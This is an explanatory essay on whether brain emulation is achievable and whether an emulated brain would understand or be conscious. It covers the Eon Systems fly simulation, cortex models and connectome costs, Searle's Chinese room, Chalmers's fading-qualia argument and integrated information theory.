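In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Futurism reported that the company's co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, wrote that the simulation connected perception to action "for the first time in a whole-brain emulation". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* presented the simulation as a complete brain joined to a virtual body.

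The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes the fly as a combination of published parts: Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual model and a virtual body called NeuroMechFly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body to the brain and back. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, but the program reads only a few of them, including two that control turning and one that sets the walking speed.

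Those neurons influence separate controllers that move the simulated legs. Engineers trained the controllers to imitate the walking of real flies, and the team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects them. Vision is "decorative" for now, since it has little effect on what the fly does. Eon Systems also says that the simulated fly lacks learning, hormones and most internal states such as hunger, and that the simulation does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

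Two weeks after the video, a team led by Bing Brunton at the University of Washington responded with a "digital sphinx", a simulation of a worm's nervous system that makes a fly's body walk. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the team trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. Because worms have no legs, the walking must have come from the training.

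According to the article, Eon's engineers used reinforcement learning in a similar way, but Eon describes imitation and hand-chosen settings. Either way, realistic walking is not evidence that the brain model is right. Srinivas Turaga, one of the researchers behind the visual model, suspects that a random network might do as well. Eon could test this by shuffling the connections of its embodied fly, as Shiu's team did with the brain model alone. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the fly was not a "full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

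Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, and the fly simulation does not meet that report's minimum standard for an emulation. The standard requires connections that grow and disappear, several interacting chemical signalling systems, and neurons with more than one compartment.

### Pieces of mammalian cortex

Mammalian brains are much larger, and until recently nobody had a detailed wiring diagram for even a small piece of one. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland tried to model one without such a diagram. In 2009 its founder, Henry Markram, said a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. Fifteen years later, the project's researchers described a model of part of a young rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses.

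The researchers generated those synapses with a program instead of tracing them in a rat. The program placed reconstructed neurons in a virtual block of tissue, connected them where their branches came close together, and removed connections until the density matched measurements. Where data on young rats were missing, the researchers used data from mice and adult rats. As the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac has objected, the wiring is realistic only in a statistical sense. The model's spontaneous activity resembled that of living cortex, and so did its responses to simulated whisker touches, although the modelled region is not the one that mainly handles whiskers.

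A smaller model of the mouse's visual cortex matched one kind of data but at first failed to match another. In 2020 Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated about 230,000 neurons, roughly 52,000 of them in detail. They adjusted the connections until the simulated firing matched recordings from mice, and independent experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about wiring. Three years later, researchers compared the model with the electric currents in the tissue and found that they didn't match. To correct this, they had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other areas.

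The MICrONS consortium (2025) mapped the wiring in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, after recording the activity of many of the neurons there while the mouse was alive. The volume contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had checked the outgoing fibres of only about 1,700 of those neurons. The map is a source of data for better models, not a simulation.

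In a related project, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial network on recordings of neural activity in mice watching films. The network predicted how the mice's neurons would respond to new films without using their wiring. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, it is a simulation, because nothing in it has to correspond to the mouse's circuits.

The largest models are feasibility tests. In 2025 a Japanese and American team ran a model of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. Wenlian Lu, Jianfeng Feng and colleagues at Fudan University (2024) had already simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,012 graphics processors. They based the large-scale connections on brain scans and adjusted the model to reproduce the changes in blood oxygen that a scanner detects in a resting person. But each point in such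 a scan averages hundreds of thousands of neurons, so many different networks would produce the same scan.

### One wiring diagram, many circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) measured how much a neural circuit's activity can vary when its wiring diagram stays the same. They studied a circuit that controls stomach movements in crabs and lobsters, in which three types of cell fire in a repeating sequence. They simulated more than 20 million versions of it, keeping the wiring diagram fixed and varying the strengths of the synapses and the electrical properties of the cells.

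Only about 2 per cent of the 20 million versions produced a rhythm like the real one, so someone who knew the wiring and guessed the rest would almost certainly have got the wrong behaviour. But that was still more than 400,000 versions, and some of these differed greatly in their synapses and cells while producing almost identical rhythms. A modeller who adjusts a simulation until it matches a recording may therefore have the wrong circuit.

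Suppose neuron A excites B, and B excites C. If the first connection has strength p and the second has strength q, and the neurons respond in proportion to their input, then

activity of C = p × q × activity of A

Recording A and C reveals only the product of p and q, because strengths of 2 and 3 give the same result as 1 and 6. An experimenter can tell these cases apart by stimulating B directly and recording how C responds, which gives q.

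This is why several groups want to do for other animals what Randi's team did for the worm. A fly has 140,000 neurons, which makes about 20 billion ordered pairs to test. Dean Pospisil and colleagues point out in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) that the connectome can help, since only about one pair in ten thousand has a synapse. Limiting the tests to those would leave about 2 million pairs. This depends on neurons with no synapse between them having little direct effect on each other, which the worm's neuropeptides give some reason to doubt.

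Most connectomes lack other information besides neuropeptides. Electron micrographs show the size of a synapse, which is a clue to its strength, but they reveal little about its receptors and often miss gap junctions. They also show a brain at one moment, after death, so they cannot show how its synapses would have changed with experience.

Most models leave out glial cells as well. In 2019 Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues found that these cells can affect an animal's behavior. When they kept a young zebrafish from moving forward as it swam, certain glial cells became more and more active until the fish gave up. A model made only of neurons could imitate this behavior, but it would do so through a different mechanism.

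The crab's circuit suggests that builders of emulations need not find one exact set of values. Real crabs also differ from one another in these values and still digest their food well. But Marder's laboratory later found that circuits with similar rhythms at normal temperatures can break down in different ways when they get too warm. Two models that fit all the data so far may likewise give different results in new conditions, which is how Landgrebe and Smith expect emulations to fail.

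### How much detail, and at what cost?

In their 2008 report, Sandberg and Bostrom listed levels of detail at which somebody might emulate a human brain, and estimated the computing power that each would need. They also estimated when a machine costing a million dollars would provide it, if computers continued to improve as they had been doing. These are some of their figures:

| Level | What the model follows | Operations per second | Year |
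|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
| Spiking network | The impulses of each neuron | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| Proteome | Also proteins and the activity of genes | 10²⁶ | 2048 |
| Single molecules | The random behaviour of each molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

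Most of the experts at their workshop thought the necessary level of detail lay somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome. Simulating the metabolome would take ten million times as much computing power as simulating the spiking network. The predicted dates were too early. Frontier, the first supercomputer officially recorded at 10¹⁸ operations per second, reached that speed in 2022 and cost about 600 million dollars.

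For models with simple neurons, Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory and the speed of communication between chips a bigger problem than arithmetic. They estimate that a mouse model needs 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. If human neurons needed the same, the 86 billion in a human brain would take 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes. That is the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 of the best graphics processors of 2025, which a government or a large company could afford.

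Getting the data would cost far more. The price of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm wiring diagram to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 each, reconstructing a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion and a human's would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would need at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes, before compression.

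Money may solve those problems, but recording a living brain is harder. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. The record for mice is about a million neurons, little more than 1 per cent of the brain. Because tissue scatters light, researchers can't use microscopes to see individual cells much deeper than a millimetre. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that anyone emulating a mammal's brain will have to infer most neurons' behaviour from their structure and molecules. They recommend learning to do this first in worms, flies and young fish, where researchers can measure nearly everything and check the inferences.

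### What critics and defenders can take from the record

Critics can fairly point out that researchers still can't reproduce the worm's ordinary range of behaviour, although they have had its wiring for forty years and more than enough computing power for most of that time. The models had enough neurons, but modellers lacked facts about how those neurons behave, and neuropeptides turned out to matter more on short timescales than most models had allowed. A human brain could contain far more such surprises, and researchers will be able to measure much less of it.

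The record gives less support to Landgrebe and Smith's stronger claim that no amount of data would be enough. Researchers have traced many of the failures to particular omissions, such as neuropeptides in the worm and background activity in the fly. When Randi's team measured what the wiring diagram doesn't show, their predictions improved without new mathematics. Shiu's equations are even simpler, but they were enough to identify neurons that control feeding in a brain of 140,000 cells. This suggests that a model can sometimes leave out most of the biology and still reproduce the function, as defenders of emulation hope.

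But the fly model's successes involve short chains from sensation to movement, where the same input usually leads to the same result. Nobody has shown that such a model can learn from its experiences over days and then behave sensibly in circumstances its builders never considered. Chalmers allows a century or more for the work, so slow progress doesn't refute him. But without a working example, his confidence still rests mainly on the general argument that biological machines can be simulated.

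A simulation of the worm could test whether an emulation can do more than repeat what its builders measured. In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how each of the worm's neurons responds to its inputs, which they expect to take thousands of hours of experiments. Modellers could build a simulation from the results and then train it as biologists train worms, by pairing a smell with food. If the simulated worm came to prefer the smell without having been fitted to data on that kind of learning, defenders of emulation would have their first real evidence that it can. If it kept failing however complete the measurements became, Landgrebe and Smith would have better evidence for their view than they have now.

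## Why did Searle hold that a simulated brain would understand nothing?

Suppose engineers emulate the brain of a woman in Beijing, and the emulation discusses stories in Chinese just as she would. Chalmers's third premise is that such an emulation would be AI, which follows easily if "AI" requires only good enough behaviour. John Searle asked whether the emulation would understand the stories, and he thought it would not understand a word if all the computer did was run a program.

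Searle (1990) accepted that computers can simulate brains. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he called this obvious, because a computer can simulate anything we can describe precisely enough as a set of steps. He thought a computer could simulate the brain in the same sense as it could simulate the weather or the New York stock market. His argument therefore doesn't depend on Landgrebe and Smith's claim that no model of a brain could be good enough.

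### The Chinese room

Searle asked whether Roger Schank's program, which answered questions about stories set in restaurants, understood those stories. He tested this by imagining himself doing the program's work.

Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and isn't sure he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese. People outside pass him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what characters to send back. He recognises the characters only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the first batch a "script", meaning background information of the kind Schank gave his program about restaurants. They call the second batch a "story", the third batch "questions", the rules a "program", and the characters he sends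 back "answers".

In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories just as well, but he understands those stories and none of the Chinese ones. He has done everything the computer does when it runs the program, so Searle concluded that the computer doesn't understand the Chinese stories either.

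Some critics objected that understanding is a matter of degree. Searle agreed that it often is, since he understood French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he understood no Chinese at all, and he thought that a programmed computer, like his car and his adding machine, understood nothing. He took the claim that an automatic door "knows" when to open as a metaphor, one that comes naturally to us because we make such tools for our own purposes.

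Some supporters of strong AI claimed that Schank's program also explained how people understand stories. In the room, Searle has the whole program but does not understand the stories, so he saw no reason to think that his understanding of English came from running a program. He admitted that he had not proved the claim false.

### A brain made of water pipes

A supporter of emulation can reply that Schank's program was nothing like a brain. Researchers at Berkeley and MIT made this objection, which Searle called the brain simulator reply. They asked him to imagine a program that simulates the sequence of neurons firing in a Chinese speaker's brain while she understands a story and answers questions about it. They asked how we could say that she understands the story if a machine running this program doesn't.

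Searle found it odd that AI researchers would suggest simulating a brain. Strong AI had appealed to people because it treated the mind as a program and the brain as mere hardware, so nobody would need to study brains to explain minds. This remark does not count against Chalmers's argument, which is about copying brains.

Searle answered the reply by changing the example. The man in the room operates a network of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese characters arrive, he looks up in his English rules which valves to open and close. After all the right "firings", the answers come out at the far end. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thought it absurd to say that the pipes do, or that the man and the pipes do together. He added that the man could in principle memorise the network and carry out the firings in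 his imagination.

Searle held that a simulated brain would understand nothing because it would copy only the pattern in which neurons fire, not the power of real neurons to produce understanding. He called this pattern a "formal shadow" of what the brain does.

The example is persuasive because plumbing seems unlikely to understand a story. But a brain consists of cells that let charged particles through their membranes, and this would seem just as unlikely if we did not already know that people with brains understand stories. The size of the task also makes our intuitions less reliable. A man who performed one operation per second would take almost a billion years to simulate one second of the woman's thinking, based on Zanichelli and colleagues' lower figure for each neuron. Searle could fairly say that speed makes no difference to the principle, but nobody has ever encountered such a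 system, so we have little basis for judging it confidently.

### Form, meaning and causal powers

The room and the pipes illustrate a general argument, which in outline is:

1. A program is a set of rules for manipulating symbols according to their form alone.
2. Thoughts have content, because they are about things.
3. The form of symbols is not enough to give them content.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, to produce thoughts.
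5. Brains produce thoughts through their causal powers.
6. So anything else that produces thoughts must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and running the right program does not guarantee this.

Philosophers call the property in step 2 intentionality. For example, the belief that it is raining is about the weather. People can express that belief in many languages using different marks, and the same marks can mean different things. A program that sorts a list of numbers follows the same steps whether the numbers are people's ages or house prices. Searle says that when a computer prints "4" in answer to "2 plus 2", it has no idea that "4" means 4.

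Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer in a robot, with a camera to see with and limbs to move, so that its symbols might get their meaning from their connections to the world. Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this, and to him they are still meaningless shapes. He added that anyone who suggests this has already conceded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. That is a fair point against strong AI as he defined it. Sandberg and Bostrom concede less, because their plan for brain emulation always included a body.

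Step 4 requires care because a running program, unlike one written on paper, is a physical process with causes and effects. Chalmers made this point with a parody in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Recipes consist of symbols, symbols are not enough to make anything crumbly, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe could never be enough to make a cake. The conclusion is false because the cook does something physical.

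Searle could answer that a program, unlike a recipe that requires flour and butter, does not require any particular material. He mentions a computer that Joseph Weizenbaum designed from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. In Searle's view, a program's only power, as a program, is to bring about its own next step, and any other powers belong to whatever is running it. The disagreement is therefore about whether the right pattern of causes is enough for understanding, or whether it also has to occur in the right kind of material.

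Searle never identified the causal powers that matter. He thought understanding was a biological phenomenon that probably depended on the brain's chemistry, as photosynthesis depends on the chemistry of leaves. But he did not claim that only neurons could produce it. He allowed that Martians might have thoughts even if their brains were made of something else, and he considered this an empirical question.

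Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded human brains as thinking machines. He even accepted that a digital computer can think, if "digital computer" means anything we can correctly describe as running a program, because he thought people fit that description. He denied only that running the right program is enough to make something think. When some researchers predicted that engineers would one day build devices with whatever causal powers thinking requires, his only objection was that they were no longer defending strong AI. The same reply applies to Chalmers's fallback position, that AI might rely on a non-computational process if the brain does.

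### Does the whole system understand?

Other researchers at Berkeley argued that Searle was asking about the wrong thing, an objection known as the systems reply. The man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stacks of Chinese writing, and the paper he works on. Perhaps the whole system understands the stories even though the man doesn't.

Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, and neither would the system, because it would be just a part of him.

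But a part can have a property that the whole lacks. For example, a man's brain weighs less than two kilograms, but the whole man weighs more. Searle therefore has to show that a part of the man cannot understand something unless the man does too. He considered the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He replied that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which.

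That accurately describes what the man knows about Chinese, but it may not accurately describe the Chinese subsystem. Suppose he has memorised the emulation of the woman in Beijing. If we ask in Chinese what a hamburger is, he writes a sensible answer, perhaps with a memory of the first one she ate, but he can't tell us in English what he wrote. The answers in Chinese draw on memories and opinions that he does not share.

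Searle would say that sensible answers are not enough. They would let the man pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging written messages, but Searle disputed that passing this test shows understanding. He complained that defenders of the systems reply simply insist that the system understands, but his own argument has a similar problem. Everyone agrees that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but supporters of strong AI never claimed that the part of a computer that carries out instructions would understand anything. To conclude that nothing in the room understands Chinese, we need another reason to think that running the program isn't enough, and the thought experiment was supposed to provide that reason.

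Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, compares the room to a computer that runs two programs at once. One pattern of causes is in the man's brain, and the other is among the marks on the paper, which affect one another with his help. He would expect two minds there, just as he might if one computer ran two sufficiently advanced AI programs.

Searle also thought the systems reply would lead to absurd results, such as the conclusion that stomachs understand. A stomach takes things in, transforms them and puts something out, and we can describe this as running a program. A defender can answer that only certain programs produce understanding and that stomachs don't run them. This answer works only if there is a fact about which programs a stomach runs, and Searle came to doubt that there is.

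### Can a wall run a word processor?

In his 1990 address, and again in his book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle argued that computation exists only relative to an observer. He said he should have seen this ten years earlier. The Chinese room was meant to show that symbols do not get their meaning from their form. Searle now added that physical things are symbols only if somebody treats them as symbols.

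Searle contrasted computers with carburettors. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but it has to produce certain physical effects, so nobody could make one out of pigeons. A computer needs only parts that we can treat as 0s and 1s, and philosophers had described computers made of trained pigeons, or of cats, mice and cheese. In one kind of circuit, 4 volts might stand for one digit and 7 volts for the other, but only by convention.

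Searle thought that, on the usual definition of computation, almost anything is a computer. He argued that so many molecules are moving in the wall behind him that some pattern among them must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs. If running a program were enough for a mind, the wall would have one too, unless having a mind depended on which pattern an observer picked out. But whether a person understands a story does not depend on who is observing them.

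The philosopher Hilary Putnam had given a more detailed argument of this kind in 1988. He considered an ordinary object, such as a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock goes through seven physical states, s₁ to s₇, one for each minute. A very simple program might only alternate between two states, A and B. If we define A as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the program requires. By grouping the rock's states differently, we can make it match any other program that takes no input.

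Chalmers replied that this matches only what the program happened to do on one occasion. To run a program, a system must also be such that it *would* have done the right thing in other circumstances. Suppose the program has the rule

(input I, state S) → (new state S′, output O)

Suppose a program has a rule that takes state S and input I to state S′ and output O. In a system that runs the program, any physical state that corresponds to S must, on receiving an input that corresponds to I, cause a state that corresponds to S′ and an output that corresponds to O. This must hold for every rule, including those the system never uses. WordStar shows a J if the user presses J and a K if the user presses K, but the wall does not respond to inputs in this way.

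Chalmers found that even this requirement was too easy to meet. For programs without input, a clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it are enough. He therefore required the system's state to have parts:

S = [S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ]

Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another in the way the program specifies. In an emulation, each part might be the state of one neuron. A system that only appeared to run the program would need every part to record everything that had happened in all the others. With only three parts, it would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size.

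Chalmers admitted that his definition does not rule out such an impostor in principle, although no realistic system could be one. He also admitted that it may be too strict, because computers move data around in memory, so the record of a simulated neuron need not stay in one region. He suggested ways to relax the definition but did not work out the details.

Others objected to appeals to what a system would have done in other circumstances. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker version of Putnam's result, that over a limited period any system open to outside influences goes through the same sequence of states as a given program does on one run. It is hard to see how cutting a connection that a computer never uses could change what the computer experiences. This worry is less serious for understanding, because someone who understands a story can answer questions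 that nobody happens to ask, whereas a recording of her answers cannot.

Shagrir raises a different problem in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*. On Chalmers's definition, one physical system can run several complex programs at once, which seems to give it several minds. Shagrir thinks such cases undermine the claim that the right computation is enough for a mind, though Chalmers is willing to accept the extra minds.

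Searle had expected someone to find a definition that excludes the wall, but he did not think it would help. We might discover a rock shaped like a chair, he said, but it functions as a chair only if somebody uses it as one. Likewise, we might discover that events in a brain have the same pattern as a running program, but they would count as computation only if somebody interpreted them that way.

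This concession gives defenders of emulation most of what they need. If the pattern is there whether or not anyone notices it, they can stop calling it computation and say that the pattern itself is enough for a mind. Searle would still disagree, but he would have to rely on his earlier argument about form and content. Chalmers concedes that his account of what it takes to run a program is the easy half of the job. The harder half is to show that minds arise from patterns of causes, which he thinks is plausible but not obvious.

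### Storms, fires and sums

Searle often compared simulated thinking with simulated storms and fires. A simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and a simulated fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood. Searle saw no more reason to suppose that a simulation of understanding understands anything, and he thought that anyone who supposed so was confusing simulation with duplication.

The comparison shows that a simulation of something need not be another instance of it. But sometimes it is. A program that emulates a 1980s games console lets people really play the old games. Searle himself typed his 1990 address on a word processor, which he described as simulating a typewriter, and what he wrote was a real address. (He mentioned it to make a different point, that we do not learn how typewriters work by studying word processors.)

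Rapaport argues that an emulation can be the real thing when the process being emulated is information processing, and he counts thinking as such a process. For example, if someone enters 17 + 25 into a program that simulates a pocket calculator, it displays 42, which is the actual sum and can be used by a shopkeeper to charge a customer. In *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind*, he adds that the computational view should be that thinking is computable, not that human brains think by computing. A machine that carried out the right computation might then think even if brains do something else.

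Searle held that a machine doesn't really multiply six by eight, because its electrical states represent numbers only because people interpret them that way. Even if a calculator does add, he argued, it doesn't understand arithmetic. He also thought the term "information processing" was ambiguous. Computers don't process information if that requires knowing what the information is about, and if it doesn't, stomachs and hurricanes process information too.

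Searle illustrated the difference with a car coming towards him. A computer model of vision takes in data about the light on his retina and produces the sentence "There is a car coming toward me", whereas his brain produces a visual experience. The objection is reasonable for a program that ends by printing a sentence, but an emulated brain would go through the same pattern of activity as the real one, and might make a robot body jump out of the way. This leaves open whether it would also have the visual experience, which is a question about consciousness.

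Rain has to be water, so a computer cannot make it by copying the way drops move. Addition can take place in brass wheels or silicon, because all that matters is how the result depends on the numbers entered. Chalmers calls a property an "organizational invariant" if it survives every change that preserves the pattern of causes among a system's parts. Flying and digestion are not organizational invariants. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, he claims that having a mind is one, and his main argument for this concerns consciousness and the gradual replacement of neurons. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, sides with Searle and holds that a computation can simulate the causal structure of thinking but not implement it.

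Whether understanding is like addition or like rain depends on what makes a thought about one thing and not another. Suppose the woman's thoughts are about hamburgers because hamburgers have caused them in the past and they lead to other thoughts and to actions such as ordering lunch. An emulation of her brain with a suitable body could have the same kinds of connections, so it could understand the word "hamburger". But if her thoughts are about hamburgers partly because of something in the chemistry of her neurons, the emulation might lack understanding, as simulated rain lacks water. Searle needs something like the second account, but he did not say what the chemistry contributes.

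An experiment could not easily settle this. A chemist can check for photosynthesis by measuring the sugar. But we usually check whether people understand a story by asking them about it, and an accurate emulation would give the same answers as the woman. To tell whether the emulation understood its answers, its builders would need good independent evidence for one theory of meaning over another.

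### What a machine without understanding could do

Searle's argument sets no limit on how well a machine could behave. He imagined a robot that behaved exactly like a person and had a computer in its skull programmed with all the synapses of a human brain. He agreed that it would be rational, even irresistible, to believe that this robot had thoughts, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he would give up that belief if he learned that a program accounted for all of the robot's behavior.

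Searle thought apes and dogs were different. We credit them with thoughts partly because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour, and partly because they have eyes, noses and skin made of much the same stuff as ours. When objectors asked how he knew, except from their behaviour, that other people understood anything, he replied that he was asking what we attribute to others when we say they have thoughts, not how we know that they have them.

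How well a machine performs a task therefore neither refutes nor supports Searle's claim. Today's chatbots answer questions about burned hamburgers far better than Schank's program did, but Searle had already allowed for a machine whose answers were perfect. If an emulation of the woman in Beijing gave confused answers, its builders might only have left out something that affects how her neurons fire. Searle claimed that the emulation would still understand nothing after they had added it.

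## Could a simulated brain be conscious?

If the robot body of the emulated woman in Beijing touched a hot pan, it would pull its hand away and say that the burn hurt. It might do this without feeling any pain. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that a creature is conscious if there is "something it is like" to be it. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the sting of a burn or the look of red, "qualia". Many people who expect an emulation to behave exactly like a person still doubt that it would have qualia.

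### A billion people with radios

The philosopher Ned Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, an excerpt from his paper "Troubles with Functionalism", imagined a body like yours with a crowd of tiny men in its head instead of a brain. Signals from the senses switch on lights, and buttons control the muscles. A card on the wall shows a letter for the system's current state. Each man has one job. For example, if the card shows G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. All the jobs together make up a machine table, a list of rules of the form

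(current state, current input) → (next state, output)

Block supposed that some table of this kind describes you well enough for the body to behave as you would. He then replaced the men with the people of China, who numbered about a billion at the time. They carry two-way radios, read the current state from satellites, and run the body for an hour.

Functionalism defines pain by its causal role. It therefore implies that if the billion people in Ned Block's thought experiment put the body they control into a state that plays this role, something is in pain, even if every citizen feels fine. Block thought this was absurd. He accused functionalism of "liberalism", by which he meant attributing minds to things that lack them. His argument left functionalists needing an independent reason to believe their view.

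Later versions often give each person a neuron to imitate instead of a line in a table, as David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson do in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*. The change matters because of an objection by Paul and Patricia Churchland, which Sayan (1987) describes in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*. The Churchlands calculated that an adequate table would need at least 10³⁰,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ people, too many for anyone to have a reliable intuition about. The eye's hundred million light-sensitive cells alone can form about that many patterns, even if each cell is simply on or off. Imitating neurons would take only 86 billion people, roughly ten times the number alive today. That version is easier to picture and closer to a brain emulation.

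Intuition might count against brains as well as Searle's water pipes, but Block replied that we already know brains can have qualia. He added that somebody designed the crowd to mimic you, which explains its screams even if it feels no pain. This second point is weaker against an emulation, whose builders would copy neurons rather than screams. The emulation would scream because its simulated neurons affected one another as the real ones do.

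### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, tried to give Block the independent reason he had asked for. He defended a "principle of organizational invariance", which holds that two systems have the same experiences if they have the same functional organisation, meaning the same pattern of causes among their parts. Chalmers required this organisation to be described in enough detail to determine how the system would behave in any situation. He proposed the principle as a law of nature and accepted that we can imagine a world where it is false.

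His first argument runs:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of your brain's organisation would have no experiences.
2. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every input just as the neuron did. They continue until you have only chips.
3. Your organisation stays the same throughout, so your behaviour does too.
4. You begin with vivid experiences and end with none, so at some stage they either vanish suddenly or fade.
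5. If they vanish suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules, can switch off a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law has jumps like that.
6. If they fade, then at some stage you watch a basketball game, see pale pink uniforms, and sincerely judge that they are bright red. You are attentive and reasoning normally, yet you are wrong about almost everything you experience.
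7. Both outcomes are implausible, so the silicon copy probably does have experiences.

Searle imagines a patient who realises that he is going blind as chips replace his neurons. The patient wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's head could correspond to this panic, because the remaining neurons fire exactly as they would have without the replacement, and the chips do only what the old neurons did.

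This argument leaves open whether silicon might produce different experiences, such as blue where you see red, so Chalmers adds a second one. If replacing the whole brain would turn red into blue, then at least one of ten equal steps in the replacement must make a noticeable difference. In his thought experiment, surgeons install the chips for that tenth of the brain as a backup circuit with a switch. As they flip the switch back and forth, your experience of an apple changes from red to blue and back, but you notice nothing, because the rest of your brain receives the same signals. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading.

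Chalmers extends the argument from chips wired together like neurons to a program on an ordinary computer. He imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, who then take over one another's work, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person is doing everything. If experience survives each change, it should also survive in a computer whose processors update stored records of simulated neurons.

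### Would you notice?

Most critics of these arguments deny that a rational person would notice the change. Block has objected that Chalmers begs the question. If experience depends on the brain's material, experience will change as the material changes, but the person may not notice. People often miss large changes in a scene while looking straight at it.

Schwitzgebel (2010) points out in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* that the replacement circuit sends exactly the same signals to the front of the brain as the original. If introspection relies on those signals, it could easily miss a real difference in experience. The set-up guarantees that the patient's judgements stay the same whatever happens to their qualia. Chalmers concedes that performing the operation would be pointless, because we already know the patient would report no change.

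Chalmers's case therefore depends on our ordinary confidence that people know roughly what they are experiencing. Patients who go blind after brain damage and insist that they can see seem to be an exception, but Chalmers says that their reasoning is impaired, whereas the patient with the chips reasons perfectly well. But our confidence is based on people whose brains were made of neurons. A sceptic who already dismisses the all-silicon copy's claim to see bright red needs some reason to trust a patient who is half silicon.

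Mogensen suggests another reply in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. If consciousness has vague boundaries, and if the brain activity behind it works only as a whole, someone with a half-replaced brain may be a borderline case of consciousness rather than a clearly conscious person who wrongly describes their faint experiences.

These critics still need to answer Chalmers, who points out that the molecules in your brain change all the time while your neurons go on doing the same jobs. If qualia depend on such molecular details, yours may be changing now without your noticing. To avoid this conclusion, critics have to say which physical details matter and why the others don't.

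### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed integrated information theory in 2004. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory holds that consciousness requires physical integration, not merely functional integration. On this view, consciousness depends on how much the parts of a physical system affect one another as a single whole. The quantity φ (phi) measures this by how much would be lost if somebody cut the system in two.

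Take two logic gates, A and B, each of which copies the other's last state. If both are on, both will be on at the next moment, with probability p = 1. Now cut the wire from A to B, so that B turns on or off at random. The probability that both will be on falls to q = 1/2, and the loss is

p × log₂(p/q) = 1 × log₂ 2 = 1

Cutting the wire from B to A causes the same loss. Now suppose that B copies A, but A responds only to signals from outside. Nothing runs from B to A, so a cut in that direction changes nothing, p = q, and the loss is 0. Because the least damaging cut determines φ, the two-way pair has a φ above 0 and the one-way pair has a φ of 0.

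The full theory applies a similar test to the system's causes and uses the lower of the two results. It then counts a group of parts as conscious only if its φ is higher than that of every overlapping group. Such a group is called a complex.

Two systems can therefore do the same job but differ in consciousness. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, describe three tiny coin counters. Each has three on/off units, and so eight possible states. An input of 1 moves the counter to its next state, and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged. All three counters give the same outputs, but their internal wiring differs, and one breaks into two smaller complexes. According to the theory, they are not equivalent in experience.

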